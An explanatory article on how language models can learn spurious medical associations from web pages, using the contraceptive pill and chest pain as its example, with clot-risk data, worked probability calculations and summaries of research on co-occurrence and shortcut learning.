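# Spurious medical associations that language models learn from web pages: how they arise, and how to detect and reduce them

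## Oral contraceptives, chest pain and what a model learns from text

A large language model, a computer program that produces text, acquires most of its medical knowledge by training on a very large body of writing, much of it from web pages. Medical topics sometimes appear together on those pages because one causes the other, as smoking causes lung cancer. They may also appear together because a drug treats the condition, the same clinic deals with both topics, or a leaflet's writer must mention a rare danger. A model trained on such text may link two topics more strongly than the medical evidence supports, or in the wrong direction, and so give a patient or doctor a misleading answer. Machine-learning researchers call such a link a spurious association.

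The link between the contraceptive pill and chest pain is a useful example because it is partly real. The combined pill contains an oestrogen and a progestogen (a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone), and it raises the risk of blood clots. A clot that lodges in the arteries of the lung, called a pulmonary embolism, can cause chest pain. But most chest pain in women who take the pill has some other cause. The pair only illustrates a possible failure, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of how language models treat it.

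It is easy to confuse how often texts that mention the pill also mention chest pain with how much taking the pill changes a woman's risk of chest pain. Anyone with a collection of web pages can count the mentions, but measuring the change in risk requires comparing women who use the pill with women who do not. A high count is compatible with a large effect on risk, a small one, or none.

### Next-token training

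Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the opening of a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the human author wrote.

Suppose a passage reads "women on the pill should seek help at once if they have sudden", and the next word is "chest". If the model gave "chest" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If it had given 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. (Both probabilities are invented.) The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. As the program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, the model becomes good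 at predicting what people write.

The penalty does not take causes into account. A case history in which the pill caused a woman's chest pain and one in which her doctors ruled the pill out both reward a model for predicting the words "chest pain" in a passage about contraception. A link that reflects physiology can therefore lower the penalty no more than one that reflects the habits of leaflet writers. Models still learn more than which words appear together, because web text also contains plain statements about causes, rates and exceptions, and a model cannot predict those well without learning some of their content. Developers also train models further after this stage, on examples and ratings of answers.

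### Co-occurrence, cause and the terms between them

Co-occurrence means that two terms or topics appear in the same page, passage or sentence. For example, EMA's *Combined hormonal contraceptives*, a web page about a safety review that the European Union's medicines regulator completed in 2013, mentions chest pain once, in a list of warning signs, and acne three times. Counting pages would give one co-occurrence for the pill and chest pain and one for the pill and acne, although the pill's medical relation to each is very different.

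A causal effect is how much an outcome would change if someone changed the supposed cause and nothing else. For the pill, it is the difference between a woman's risk while taking it and her risk over the same months without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare women who take the pill with women who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

A confounder is a third factor that influences two others, making them vary together. Many arise from prescribing decisions. Alexandria Wells, an obstetrician quoted in Medical Brief's *Some hormonal contraceptives linked to clots*, pointed out that clinicians commonly give progestogen-only methods to patients who already have a higher risk of clotting. That prior risk affects both the prescription and the chance of a clot, so the method may look more dangerous than it is.

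The US regulator, the FDA, faced a related problem with pills containing drospirenone, a newer progestogen. Some studies had reported up to three times the clot risk of pills with other progestogens, and others had found no difference. The FDA (2012) noted that the studies did not account for patient characteristics that may influence prescribing and probably also affect clotting. It added the findings to the labels but said it was unclear whether drospirenone caused the excess risk.

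A spurious association is a statistical link that does not reflect the causal relation people think it shows, even if the underlying count is accurate. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because it predicted well in training, although the task is about something else. For example, a model would be using a shortcut if it answered "pulmonary embolism" whenever a question contained both "pill" and "chest pain", regardless of what the question said about fever, cough or a fall from a bicycle.

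### Clot rates with and without the pill

Venous thromboembolism includes clots in the deep veins, usually of the leg, and pulmonary embolism. According to EMA, it affects about 2 in 10,000 women a year among those who are neither pregnant nor using a combined hormonal contraceptive. Among users, the figure is about 5 to 7 in 10,000 when the progestogen is levonorgestrel, norethisterone or norgestimate, and about 9 to 12 when it is drospirenone, gestodene or desogestrel. EMA had no estimate at the time for pills containing dienogest. A later review, *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*, gives the agency's updated figure as 8 to 11 for dienogest with ethinylestradiol, the usual synthetic oestrogen.

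*Contemporary hormonal contraception and risk of venous thromboembolism* (Yonis et al., JAMA, 2025) used Denmark's national registers of prescriptions and hospital diagnoses to follow 1,397,235 women aged 15 to 49. Over about 8.5 million person-years, 2,691 of them had a first clot. The table gives some of the results as Medical Brief reproduces them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Clots per 10,000 women a year | Adjusted rate ratio against no use | Extra clots per 10,000 women a year |
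|---|---|---|---|
| No hormonal method | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) | 1 | 0 |
| Combined pill | 10.0 (9.2 to 10.9) | 4.6 (4.2 to 5.0) | 8.0 (7.2 to 8.7) |
| Progestogen-only pill | 3.6 (2.8 to 4.7) | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.6) |
| Hormonal intrauterine device | 2.1 (1.7 to 2.6) | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.1) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) |
| Progestogen injection | 11.9 (4.4 to 25.6) | 5.7 (3.5 to 9.3) | 9.9 (0.5 to 19.3) |

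The excess varied widely among combined pills, from 3.0 extra clots per 10,000 women a year for pills with 20 micrograms of oestrogen and levonorgestrel (an estimate whose interval includes zero) to 14.2 for pills with third-generation progestogens. The researchers excluded women with a history of thrombosis, cancer and several other conditions, so the rates describe fairly healthy women. They had body mass index and smoking status for only about a quarter of the cohort, and the associations held when they adjusted for both. Yonis stressed in Healio's *Blood clot risk varies by hormonal contraception type used, personalized counseling needed* (2025) that these events are rare.

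Clot risk also varies with age and time since starting the pill. *Proposal for targeted, neo-evolutionary-oriented secondary prevention of early-onset endometriosis and adenomyosis*, a review of hormonal treatment in young patients, gives 4 to 11 clots per 100,000 a year in average-risk adolescents and 10 to 30 per 100,000 in young pill users. The rate for young users, equal to 1 to 3 per 10,000, is roughly that of an average adult woman who takes nothing. *Epidemiology and Risk Assessment of Pediatric Venous Thromboembolism*, also a review, reports that users of combined pills have three to five times the risk of non-users, and that the risk is highest in the first three months of use and plateaus after about a year.

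The clot risk on the pill is usually compared with the risk in pregnancy, since the pill prevents pregnancy. The FDA places the risk on any birth control pill above that of non-users and below that of pregnancy and the weeks after birth. Published figures for pregnancy vary a good deal. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* gives 20 per 10,000 for pregnant and postpartum women together, while *Venous thromboembolism in women* gives 29 during pregnancy and 300 to 400 after delivery. Both papers rank the risks in the same order.

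The evidence on progestogen-only pills is less settled. An earlier study, *Risk of venous thromboembolism from use of oral contraceptives*, found no increase in confirmed clots among their users, whereas the 2025 Danish figures show a rate ratio of 1.8. Wells's point about prescribing applies to the newer figure, because women whom doctors steer away from oestrogen are already more likely to develop clots. A small real increase and no increase both remain plausible. The evidence does not support treating a progestogen-only pill as though it carried the risk of a combined one. In the Danish figures, progestogen-only pills were associated with 1.6 extra clots per 10,000 women a year, and combined pills with 8.0.

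### Heart attack and stroke

The pill can also lead to chest pain through a heart attack, because clots can form in arteries too. Yonis, Løkkegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Stroke and myocardial infarction with contemporary hormonal contraception*, followed 2,025,691 Danish women between 1996 and 2021, for some 22 million person-years. They counted 4,730 ischaemic strokes, in which a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood, and 2,072 heart attacks. These events are rarer than venous clots, so the rates here are per 100,000 women a year. There were 8 heart attacks among women not using hormonal contraception, 18 among those on combined pills and 13 among those on progestogen-only pills. The stroke rates for the same groups were 18, 39 and 33.

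After adjustment, combined pills were associated with twice the rate of both events, or 10 extra heart attacks and 21 extra strokes per 100,000 women a year. For progestogen-only pills, the estimate was 4 extra heart attacks, with an interval from 1 fewer to 9 more. *New study adds to evidence of stroke and heart attack risk*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, converts the combined-pill figures into one extra stroke for every 4,760 women who use the pill for a year and one extra heart attack for every 10,000. It also cautions that an observational study cannot establish cause and effect, since unmeasured differences between users and non-users may remain.

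By contrast, an analysis summarised by Käypä hoito, the Finnish clinical guideline service, found that users of combined pills had no higher risk of heart attack or ischaemic stroke than non-users (an odds ratio of 1.0), except on pills with 50 micrograms of oestrogen or more. The arterial risk is therefore less certain than the venous risk, and it is small in absolute terms on either estimate. Medical writing is not always this cautious. *Low dose combined oral contraceptives induced thrombotic anterior wall myocardial infarction* (Rahhal, Khir and colleagues, 2020) describes one 35-year-old woman who had a heart attack six months after starting the pill. The word "induced" presents the pill as the cause, which a single case cannot establish, although the paper's abstract describes the arterial risk of combined pills as uncertain.

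### From the pill to the pain

The combined pill can cause chest pain mainly through a blood clot that leads to a pulmonary embolism. The pill's oestrogen raises the level of proteins that promote clots, lowers two that restrain them (protein S and antithrombin), and makes the blood less responsive to a third restraint, protein C. In a few women a clot then forms in a deep vein, most often in the leg. Part of it may break loose, travel through the right side of the heart and block an artery in the lung. The blockage can cause sudden breathlessness and chest pain, which is often sharp and worsens with each breath.

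Each step on this path often does not lead to the next. Most pill users never have a clot, and many clots stay in the leg. In a French cohort of 4.9 million women on combined pills, which Käypä hoito also summarises, there were 33 pulmonary embolisms per 100,000 woman-years, or about 3 per 10,000. Chest pain also has many causes unrelated to the pill, including strained muscles, acid reflux, chest infections and panic attacks.

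These figures give a rough upper limit for the answer to the second opening question. In the Danish cohorts, combined pills were associated with 8 extra venous clots and 1 extra heart attack per 10,000 women a year. If the pill caused all of these and each one brought on chest pain, it would give chest pain to about 9 additional women in 10,000 each year by these routes. The assumption about chest pain is certainly too generous, because many leg clots do not cause it. This number can't be estimated from how often texts about the pill mention chest pain.

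### Why leaflets carry the warning

Pill leaflets mention chest pain because it can be a symptom of pulmonary embolism, which is dangerous and treatable. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a study of the French figures, calls pulmonary embolism the most serious form of venous clotting and reports that users knew little of the risk and health professionals appeared to underestimate it. In December 2012 a young Frenchwoman sued a manufacturer and the national medicines agency after a disabling stroke on a third-generation pill, which led to a public outcry. France asked for a European review two months later.

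The review concluded that the benefits of combined contraceptives outweigh their risks, and a binding decision in January 2014 required updated product information for every such contraceptive in the EU. EMA advises users to seek medical help immediately if they have chest pain, a cough, fast breathing or breathlessness that comes on suddenly for no clear reason, swelling or severe pain in a leg, or weakness or numbness in the face or a limb. In *Benefits of combined hormonal contraceptives (CHCs) continue to outweigh risks* (2014), the agency also asks clinicians to raise awareness of these signs when they prescribe, and always to consider a clot when a user has symptoms.

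This is sound advice, and it produces a lot of text in which the pill and chest pain appear close together, which has little to do with how often users have chest pain. A warning list describes what a clot might feel like, but a woman with chest pain wants to know how likely a clot is, given her pain. The answers can be very different, because a symptom that is common in a rare disease may occur even more often without it.

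### A worked calculation

The reverse question has a simple arithmetic, which the following invented case shows. Suppose that 1% of young women with a certain kind of chest pain, none of them on the pill, have a pulmonary embolism. Suppose also that pill use multiplies the odds by 3, the lower end of the three- to fivefold range above. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

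- Starting odds: 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101
- Odds on the pill: 3 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.0303
- Back to a probability: 0.0303 / 1.0303 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9%

Counting women shows why the factor applies to the odds. Out of 1,000 women with this pain who do not take the pill, 10 have an embolism and 990 have something else. In a comparable population of pill users, embolisms are three times as frequent and the other causes are equally frequent, so 30 women out of 1,020 with this pain, or 2.9%, have an embolism. Ten of the 30 would have had one anyway, so the pill explains the pain of the other 20, or about 2% of the 1,020.

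The pill therefore raises the probability, but another cause remains far more likely. This is still true with the Danish ratio of 4.6 instead of 3, which gives 4.4%, and with the ratio of 1.8 for progestogen-only pills, which gives 1.8%. The starting probability has a much larger effect. If a woman also has a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness, so that her probability without the pill would be 10%, the same factor of 3 raises it to 25%.

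The calculation assumes that pill users have, and report, other kinds of chest pain as often as anyone else. If the warning leads some of them to see a doctor about pains that other women would ignore, embolism makes up a smaller share of the cases that doctors see. Even a 2.9% probability is too high to dismiss, because an embolism can kill. A good answer to such a patient mentions the possibility, includes questions about features that would raise or lower it, and strongly recommends prompt assessment, without stating that the pill is the cause.

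### How a model could get it wrong

The crudest way a model could depart from that answer is to attribute any chest pain in a pill user to the pill. A subtler error is to treat the pill as one of several possible causes but rank embolism above a diagnosis that the details support better. For example, a model might rank embolism above a strained muscle in a woman who has pain when one rib is pressed the day after she moved furniture.

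A model could also extend the risk of combined pills to progestogen-only ones, and some published text makes this mistake easier. Medical Brief opens its report on the Danish study by suggesting that some progestogen-only contraceptives may carry a clot risk similar to that of certain combined pills. That suggestion is based on an injection, medroxyprogesterone, which had a rate ratio of 5.7. A reader who remembers only "progestogen-only" will apply that figure to a pill with a ratio of 1.8.

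The opposite error is to miss a real warning, for example by reassuring a woman who started a combined pill six weeks ago and now has sharp chest pain and breathlessness. This is the most dangerous of these errors, and a careless attempt to fix the others could cause it. Training a model simply to stop connecting the pill with chest pain would remove the true part of the link along with the false part. Test cases that differ only in the contraceptive, or only in the symptoms, can help to tell the errors apart.

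Language models make mistakes of these general kinds in women's health. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 clinicians, pharmacists and researchers to write realistic questions, and gave each question to one of 13 models. From 345 questions they kept 96 that had drawn a wrong answer, and put those to all 13 models. The original fault was a missing or implausible diagnosis in 12 of the 96, and a failure to recognise urgency in 9. About 60% of the time, the models repeated the fault that the experts had identified. The best model, GPT-5, did so in 47% of cases.

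The 60% failure rate overstates how often a woman with an ordinary question would get a bad answer, because the questions were selected after a model had already failed them. A single evaluator did the final marking, and developers have since released newer models. Gruber and colleagues suggest shortcut learning and spurious correlations in medical training data as one source of bias, but they did not test for either, and none of their categories is specific to contraception. The benchmark makes the errors listed above credible, but it does not show that any model makes them about the pill and chest pain, or that shared web pages cause them.

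### The contrast with acne

Many web pages also mention acne and the pill together, but certain pills tend to reduce acne. *Venous thromboembolism in women* lists acne among the conditions that oral contraceptives treat. A survey that looked only at who takes the pill and who has had acne might well find an association, because some women were prescribed the pill for their acne. Someone who read that association as harm would wrongly conclude that the pill makes acne worse.

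Diane 35 combines the progestogen cyproterone acetate with ethinylestradiol. It prevents pregnancy by suppressing ovulation, but regulators authorised it to treat acne and other hormone-related conditions, not as a contraceptive in its own right. In 2013, because of the risk of clots, EMA restricted it to women of reproductive age with excessive hair growth or moderate to severe acne related to androgens (male-type hormones). For acne, doctors were to prescribe it only after creams and antibiotics had failed. A page about Diane 35 will therefore mention contraception, acne and thromboembolism within a few sentences of one another. The drug relieves acne and makes clots more likely, but a count of how often the terms appear together doesn't distinguish between these effects.

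## How topics that share pages become linked in a model

A model can learn to link the contraceptive pill with chest pain more strongly than the medical evidence supports, even if every page in its training text is medically accurate. Training scores a model on how well it predicts pages, and health pages often mention both topics while most other pages mention neither.

### What the training loss favours

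The training loss is the average penalty over the training text. In an invented example, a certain opening about the pill occurs 1,000 times in that text, and the next word is "chest" 300 times. If the model gives "chest" a probability of q each time, its average penalty for telling "chest" from all other words is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). The table gives this penalty for four values of q.

| Probability given to "chest" | Average penalty |
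|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |

The penalty is lowest at 0.3, the frequency in the text. The value in the top row, 9 in 10,000, is the rough upper limit estimated earlier for the yearly chance that a combined pill causes a woman chest pain. A model that used this medical figure to predict the next word would receive more than three times the lowest penalty.

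The same holds for any number of possible next words. If p stands for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities, the average penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which reflects how varied people's writing is, and no model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, plotted this lower limit on the loss for a small set of invented facts. Their model's loss fell until it reached the entropy of the text, after which more training could barely reduce it further.

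A model that links two topics because they share pages is therefore predicting text correctly. The link becomes an error only when somebody reads it as a claim about patients. The next section covers whether models themselves turn such links into statements about causes.

Models do not reach the lowest possible loss on web text. Most long openings occur only once, so a model cannot learn a separate frequency for each. It has to treat similar openings alike and learn averages over many pages, and these averages include patterns common to whole classes of pages.

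### Pointwise mutual information in a toy corpus

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two terms share a page than they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of pages that mention x, and P(x, y) is the share that mention both terms. A PMI of 0 means the terms share pages as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they do so less often. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected shared pages.

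The following corpus of 1,000 pages is invented. It consists of 100 health leaflets and 900 pages of other kinds.

| Page type | Pages | Mention the pill | Mention chest pain | Mention both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health leaflets | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Other pages | 900 | 9 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 69 | 58 | 24.2 | 4.0 |

The 0.2 is the expected number of pages, 9 × 18 / 900 = 0.18, rounded. In a corpus 50 times as large, the expected number would be 9.

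Of the 100 leaflets, 60 mention the pill and 40 mention chest pain, so 24 would be expected to mention both by chance, which matches the table. A leaflet that mentions the pill is therefore no more likely than the others to mention chest pain. The terms are also independent among the other pages, so the PMI within each page type is 0.

In the pooled corpus, the two terms would appear together by chance on 69 × 58 / 1,000 ≈ 4.0 pages, but they share about 24.2. That is about 6 times as many, a PMI of about 2.6 bits. This association arises entirely because leaflets mention both terms far more often than other pages do.

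Real leaflets probably also link the two terms directly, because regulators ask manufacturers to warn pill users about chest pain. If the terms shared 30 leaflets instead of 24, with the other totals unchanged, the ratio within leaflets would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the pooled ratio from about 6 to about 7.5. An analyst who looked only at the pooled ratio could not tell that most of it came from mixing page types. Even the ratio of 1.25 would reflect only how leaflet writers use the two terms.

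### What a short prompt leaves out

A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would give different answers depending on how much the prompt, the text a user enters, revealed about the kind of page. Suppose that the prompt mentions the pill and contains no other clue. Of the 69 pages that mention the pill, 60 are leaflets, so the prompt most probably comes from a leaflet. The probability that the page also mentions chest pain is the sum of two parts:

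- From leaflets: 60/69 × 40% ≈ 34.8%
- From other pages: 9/69 × 2% ≈ 0.3%
- Total: about 35%

For a page that does not mention the pill, the same calculation gives about 3.6%, so chest pain is almost ten times as likely to appear on a page that mentions the pill. But if the prompt already shows that the page is a leaflet, for example because it opens with instructions to keep the leaflet for later, the probability of chest pain appearing is 40% whether or not the pill is mentioned. If the prompt is clearly from some other kind of page, the probability is 2% either way.

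In the short prompt, "pill" is a clue to the page type, and the page type predicts "chest pain". This can happen even if the model has learned no direct connection between the two terms. A patient who types a few words into a chat window gives the model little information about what kind of text should follow, so the link pooled across page types can affect the answer.

Real prompts usually contain more clues than this one, such as spelling, tone and the use of "I", which can help distinguish a patient's question from a leaflet. A good model will use those clues, and how much of the pooled link remains when it does has to be measured.

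### Other sources of links without a cause

The toy corpus isolates one cause of these links, the page type, which is a confounder because it affects whether a page mentions each term. Links can also arise from the selection of what gets written, repeated text, and lists that omit frequencies.

Unlike a confounder, selection can link two things that are unrelated in the population. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 women use the pill, and 500 have chest pain in a given year. The two are independent, so 5% of both users and non-users have chest pain, and 100 women have both. If people write about 20% of the women with both and 2% of all the others, the resulting pages describe 58 pill users, of whom 20 (34%) have chest pain, and 160 non-users, of whom 8 (5%) do. Medical journals select cases in a similar way, because doctors write case reports about heart attacks in young women on the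 pill but not about uneventful years on it.

A developer wants a model to learn P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X in the world, but the training text provides P(Y | X, S = 1), where S = 1 means that the case was included in the collection. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, used gender and date to look for the effect of this difference in BERT large and RoBERTa large, two older models that fill in missing words. Women make up a larger share of the people with Wikipedia biographies in later years because their access to the resources that lead to fame has grown, although their share of the population has not increased.

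McMilin left the subject of simple sentences blank, as in "___ was a teenager, in 1953", and varied the year from 1801 to 2011. McMilin gave each model over 700 such sentences and added up the probability of male and female words among the top five predictions. Female words became more probable as the year got later. The correlation was above 0.75 both in the original models and in versions McMilin had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Similar sentences with country names showed a somewhat weaker association.

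A third set of sentences used the names of forums on Reddit, a discussion site, ordered by the share of women among their commenters. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. The association between forum and gender was roughly five to ten times as strong in RoBERTa as in BERT. Selection would produce this difference, but the two models also differ in other ways, and some forum topics are not gender-neutral. McMilin inferred the selection process from background knowledge and did not vary it, so the results support selection as an explanation but do not rule out others.

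There seems to be no research on how repeated boilerplate and bare lists of side effects influence medical associations of this kind, but the possible effect can be calculated. Suppose that 50 pharmacy sites copy one leaflet that mentions both the pill and chest pain, adding 50 pages to the toy corpus. Among pages that mention the pill, the share that also mention chest pain rises from 35% to 62%, although the copies contain no new medical information. The pooled PMI stays at about 2.6 bits because the copies make each term more common as well as the pair. But the training loss depends on the conditional frequency, so the model would assign a higher probability to chest pain when the pill is mentioned, even though the PMI did not rise.

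A list of side effects without frequencies gives every item the same weight. If the pill gave 1 user in 20 a headache (an invented figure), headaches would be about 60 times as common as the extra blood clots in the Danish cohort, which numbered 8 per 10,000 women a year. Yet a list that includes both adds one co-occurrence with the pill for each. A model can learn the difference from pages that state the rates, but not from the list. Lists also tend to mix side effects with the warning signs of complications, so a reader can easily mistake chest pain for a common side effect of the pill.

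### Co-occurrence and factual errors

Experiments on general knowledge show that models rely on how often two terms appear in the same document. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. Because the Pile is public, they could count how many of its documents contained both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Canada and Ottawa. They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", using facts from LAMA, a benchmark that covers 41 kinds of relation.

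Accuracy fell as the correct answer became rarer in documents about the subject, at every model size and after Kang and Choi had trained the models further on similar facts. They also tried a rule that ignored the relation and chose the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers that suited the relation, this rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as the largest of the four models. Counting shared documents is thus often a good strategy, which helps explain why a model would learn it.

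In 38% of the 6-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, the wrong word shared more documents with the subject than the correct word did. For example, the model named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Google shared 5,167 documents with Bell Labs, while Nokia shared 1,744. The figure rose to 95% for the facts whose correct answer appeared least often with the subject. A high figure is expected here, because almost any plausible wrong answer will share more documents with the subject than a correct answer that hardly ever appears with it. Better evidence is that the model's answers in this group appeared, on average, in 26% of the subject's documents, compared with 1% for the correct answers.

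As a remedy, Kang and Choi removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the facts from the further training, starting with those whose subject and object appeared together most often. The model then learned the rare facts in the training set better and the common ones worse. The filtering made almost no difference on facts the model had not seen in this training.

These results are correlations, and they have a confounder. Documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa often state that Ottawa is the capital. A model that learned only from such statements, and not from co-occurrence itself, would still do better on pairs that share many documents.

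The most direct test would be to change the counts, train the model again and see whether its answers change. That is expensive for large models, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effect from existing models and text. They drew a diagram of what they assumed to influence what, and then used a standard adjustment for confounders:

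P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The term do(X) means that someone sets X rather than just observing it, and the sum runs over the values of the confounder Z. In the toy corpus, Z is the page type. The adjusted probability of chest pain on a page is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8% whether or not the page mentions the pill, so the difference between 35% and 3.6% disappears.

Elazar and colleagues asked whether a model becomes more likely to give an answer because it is the one that appears most often with the subject. They compared each most common answer with the next most common one for the same subject and sentence pattern, adjusting for how many sentences each answer shared with the subject. They also wrote 194 patterns that changed the relation but kept the type of answer, such as "is located next to the border with" in place of "is located in". A model should change its answer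 for these patterns if it uses the relation rather than depending on the subject alone.

Being the most frequent partner made an answer 18.5 percentage points more likely from BERT-base and 19.8 points more likely from BERT-large. The effect averaged 17.8 points over 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data. Seeing the exact sentence in training made BERT-base only 3 points more likely to give the answer. In untrained models with random parameters, the co-occurrence effect was within half a point of zero.

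The effect varied widely around this average. It was nearly zero for a person's occupation and 2 points for place of birth, but 58 points for capitals and manufacturers. RoBERTa-base, which the researchers retrained on BERT's text, depended more on the sentence pattern (16.6 points) than on the subject (5.8 points). A figure for one relation or model is therefore weak evidence about another, and the researchers did not test drug side effects. The estimates are also valid only if no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the answers. The researchers call this assumption untestable and left it to future work to analyze how much a violation would matter.

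A model that has never read where Enrico Fermi was born can reasonably guess Rome from association, as Elazar and colleagues point out. They consider such guesses a sign of poor learning in their study because the facts they tested came from Wikipedia, which was in the training text. A model that has read the clot rates for each type of pill also has little reason to guess from co-occurrence.

### Learning a fact and learning which words go together

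A model may link two words without being able to use the relation between them. Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 pairs of facts that no model could have been trained on, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lions. They presented the facts in two kinds of text. The first stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The second identified the answer through a temporary detail. For example, a passage might say that Copperton is green, give the colours of other cities, and end by saying that the capital of Andoria is green. Several cities appear with Andoria equally often in such a passage, so a model cannot identify the capital from co-occurrence.

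The researchers trained three existing models further on each kind of text and gave them questions of increasing difficulty. An example of a two-step question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training text | Simple question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Direct | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
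| LLaMA 3 8B | Indirect | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Direct | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Indirect | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Direct | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Indirect | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

Models trained on direct statements answered simple questions perfectly but often failed when they had to use the fact in another way. They also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model with this fault would be about as likely to write "chest pain" after "the pill does not cause" as after "the pill causes".

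Zhang, Li and Wu also undid the training layer by layer. (A model of this type processes text through a stack of layers.) The models stored what they had learned about co-occurrence mostly in the middle layers, and the knowledge they could use in reasoning in the lowest third.

This suggested two remedies. One is to rewrite facts in the indirect form. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, this raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on multi-step questions from 61.3% to 74.6%, and the 70B model's from 77.9% to 85.7%. The other remedy, which the researchers call active forgetting, keeps the direct text. After a first round of training, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their earlier values and trained again. Resetting removes most of the co-occurrence knowledge, so the loss rises and the lower layers have something to learn again. On the invented facts, the 8B model's score on two-step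 questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. On the recent Wikipedia facts, the gain was smaller, from 61.3% to 66.2%.

Both remedies apply to facts that a developer adds to a model that has already been trained. The experiments did not cover the original training, which uses billions of sentences, and turning ordinary prose into indirect text would take extensive rewriting. The facts in the experiments were also true by design. The results show that models can learn that two things appear together without learning how they are related, but they do not show what happens when appearing together suggests a relation that is false or exaggerated.

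### Sentence structure as a cue

Models can also learn to associate a sentence's structure with a subject area. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines that structure as the sentence's sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. Shaib and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own sentence structure. The wording was neutral and stated only that two things were related. The researchers then tested the models with the original structure and with structures from other subject areas.

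With the familiar structure, the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters named the correct partner 92% to 94% of the time. With a borrowed structure, the figures fell to 42%, 51% and 40%, although the correct partner was the same. Replacing important words in the familiar structure with their opposites left accuracy at 90% or more. Using random words of the right parts of speech reduced it to between 13% and 24%, so the models did not rely on structure alone.

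Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. On a task that asks whether a short message is positive or negative, they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms. OLMo 2 7B was then 85% accurate on prompts with structures it handled well and 48% accurate on prompts with other structures. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 69% and 36%. However, a prompt counted as familiar if the model had already answered its original version correctly, which makes some of the drop inevitable. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question, and they call their results for it speculative.

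For the pill, this means that sentence structure can also be a clue to the page type. Sentences such as "Seek medical help immediately if you have" have a structure typical of leaflets, and a patient who copies that phrasing might prompt more leaflet-like text than one who writes casually. Nobody seems to have tested this, but testers who reword a question should be aware that the structure alone may change the answer.

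### Whether larger models are less affected

If the link correctly predicts text, there is little reason to expect a larger model to lose it. A larger model's probabilities are closer to the frequencies in the text, and the pooled link is one of those frequencies. But a larger model may also be better at using small clues in a prompt, so it could depend less on the pooled link when the prompt contains enough of them.

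Most of the measurements support the first part of this reasoning. Kang and Choi found that larger models answered more questions correctly but still did worse on pairs that rarely appear together. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, though the researchers had to use counts from the Pile because those models' training text is unpublished. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) likewise found that scale mainly improved recall of popular facts. In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, four sizes of the ALBERT model had co-occurrence effects between 14.0 and 16.5 points, with no clear trend by size.

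In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and controlled how strongly surnames predicted details such as place of birth. When the link was strong, models recalled details about people in their training data less accurately. They were also less likely to decline to answer questions about people who were not in the data, even after training to do so. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

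Models can also pick up correlations during later training on example answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, which were trained on the same set of example answers. In that set, replies to the phrase "Write a Python function" happened to leave out the usual introductory sentence. All three models learned such accidental patterns, and the smallest reproduced them most consistently.

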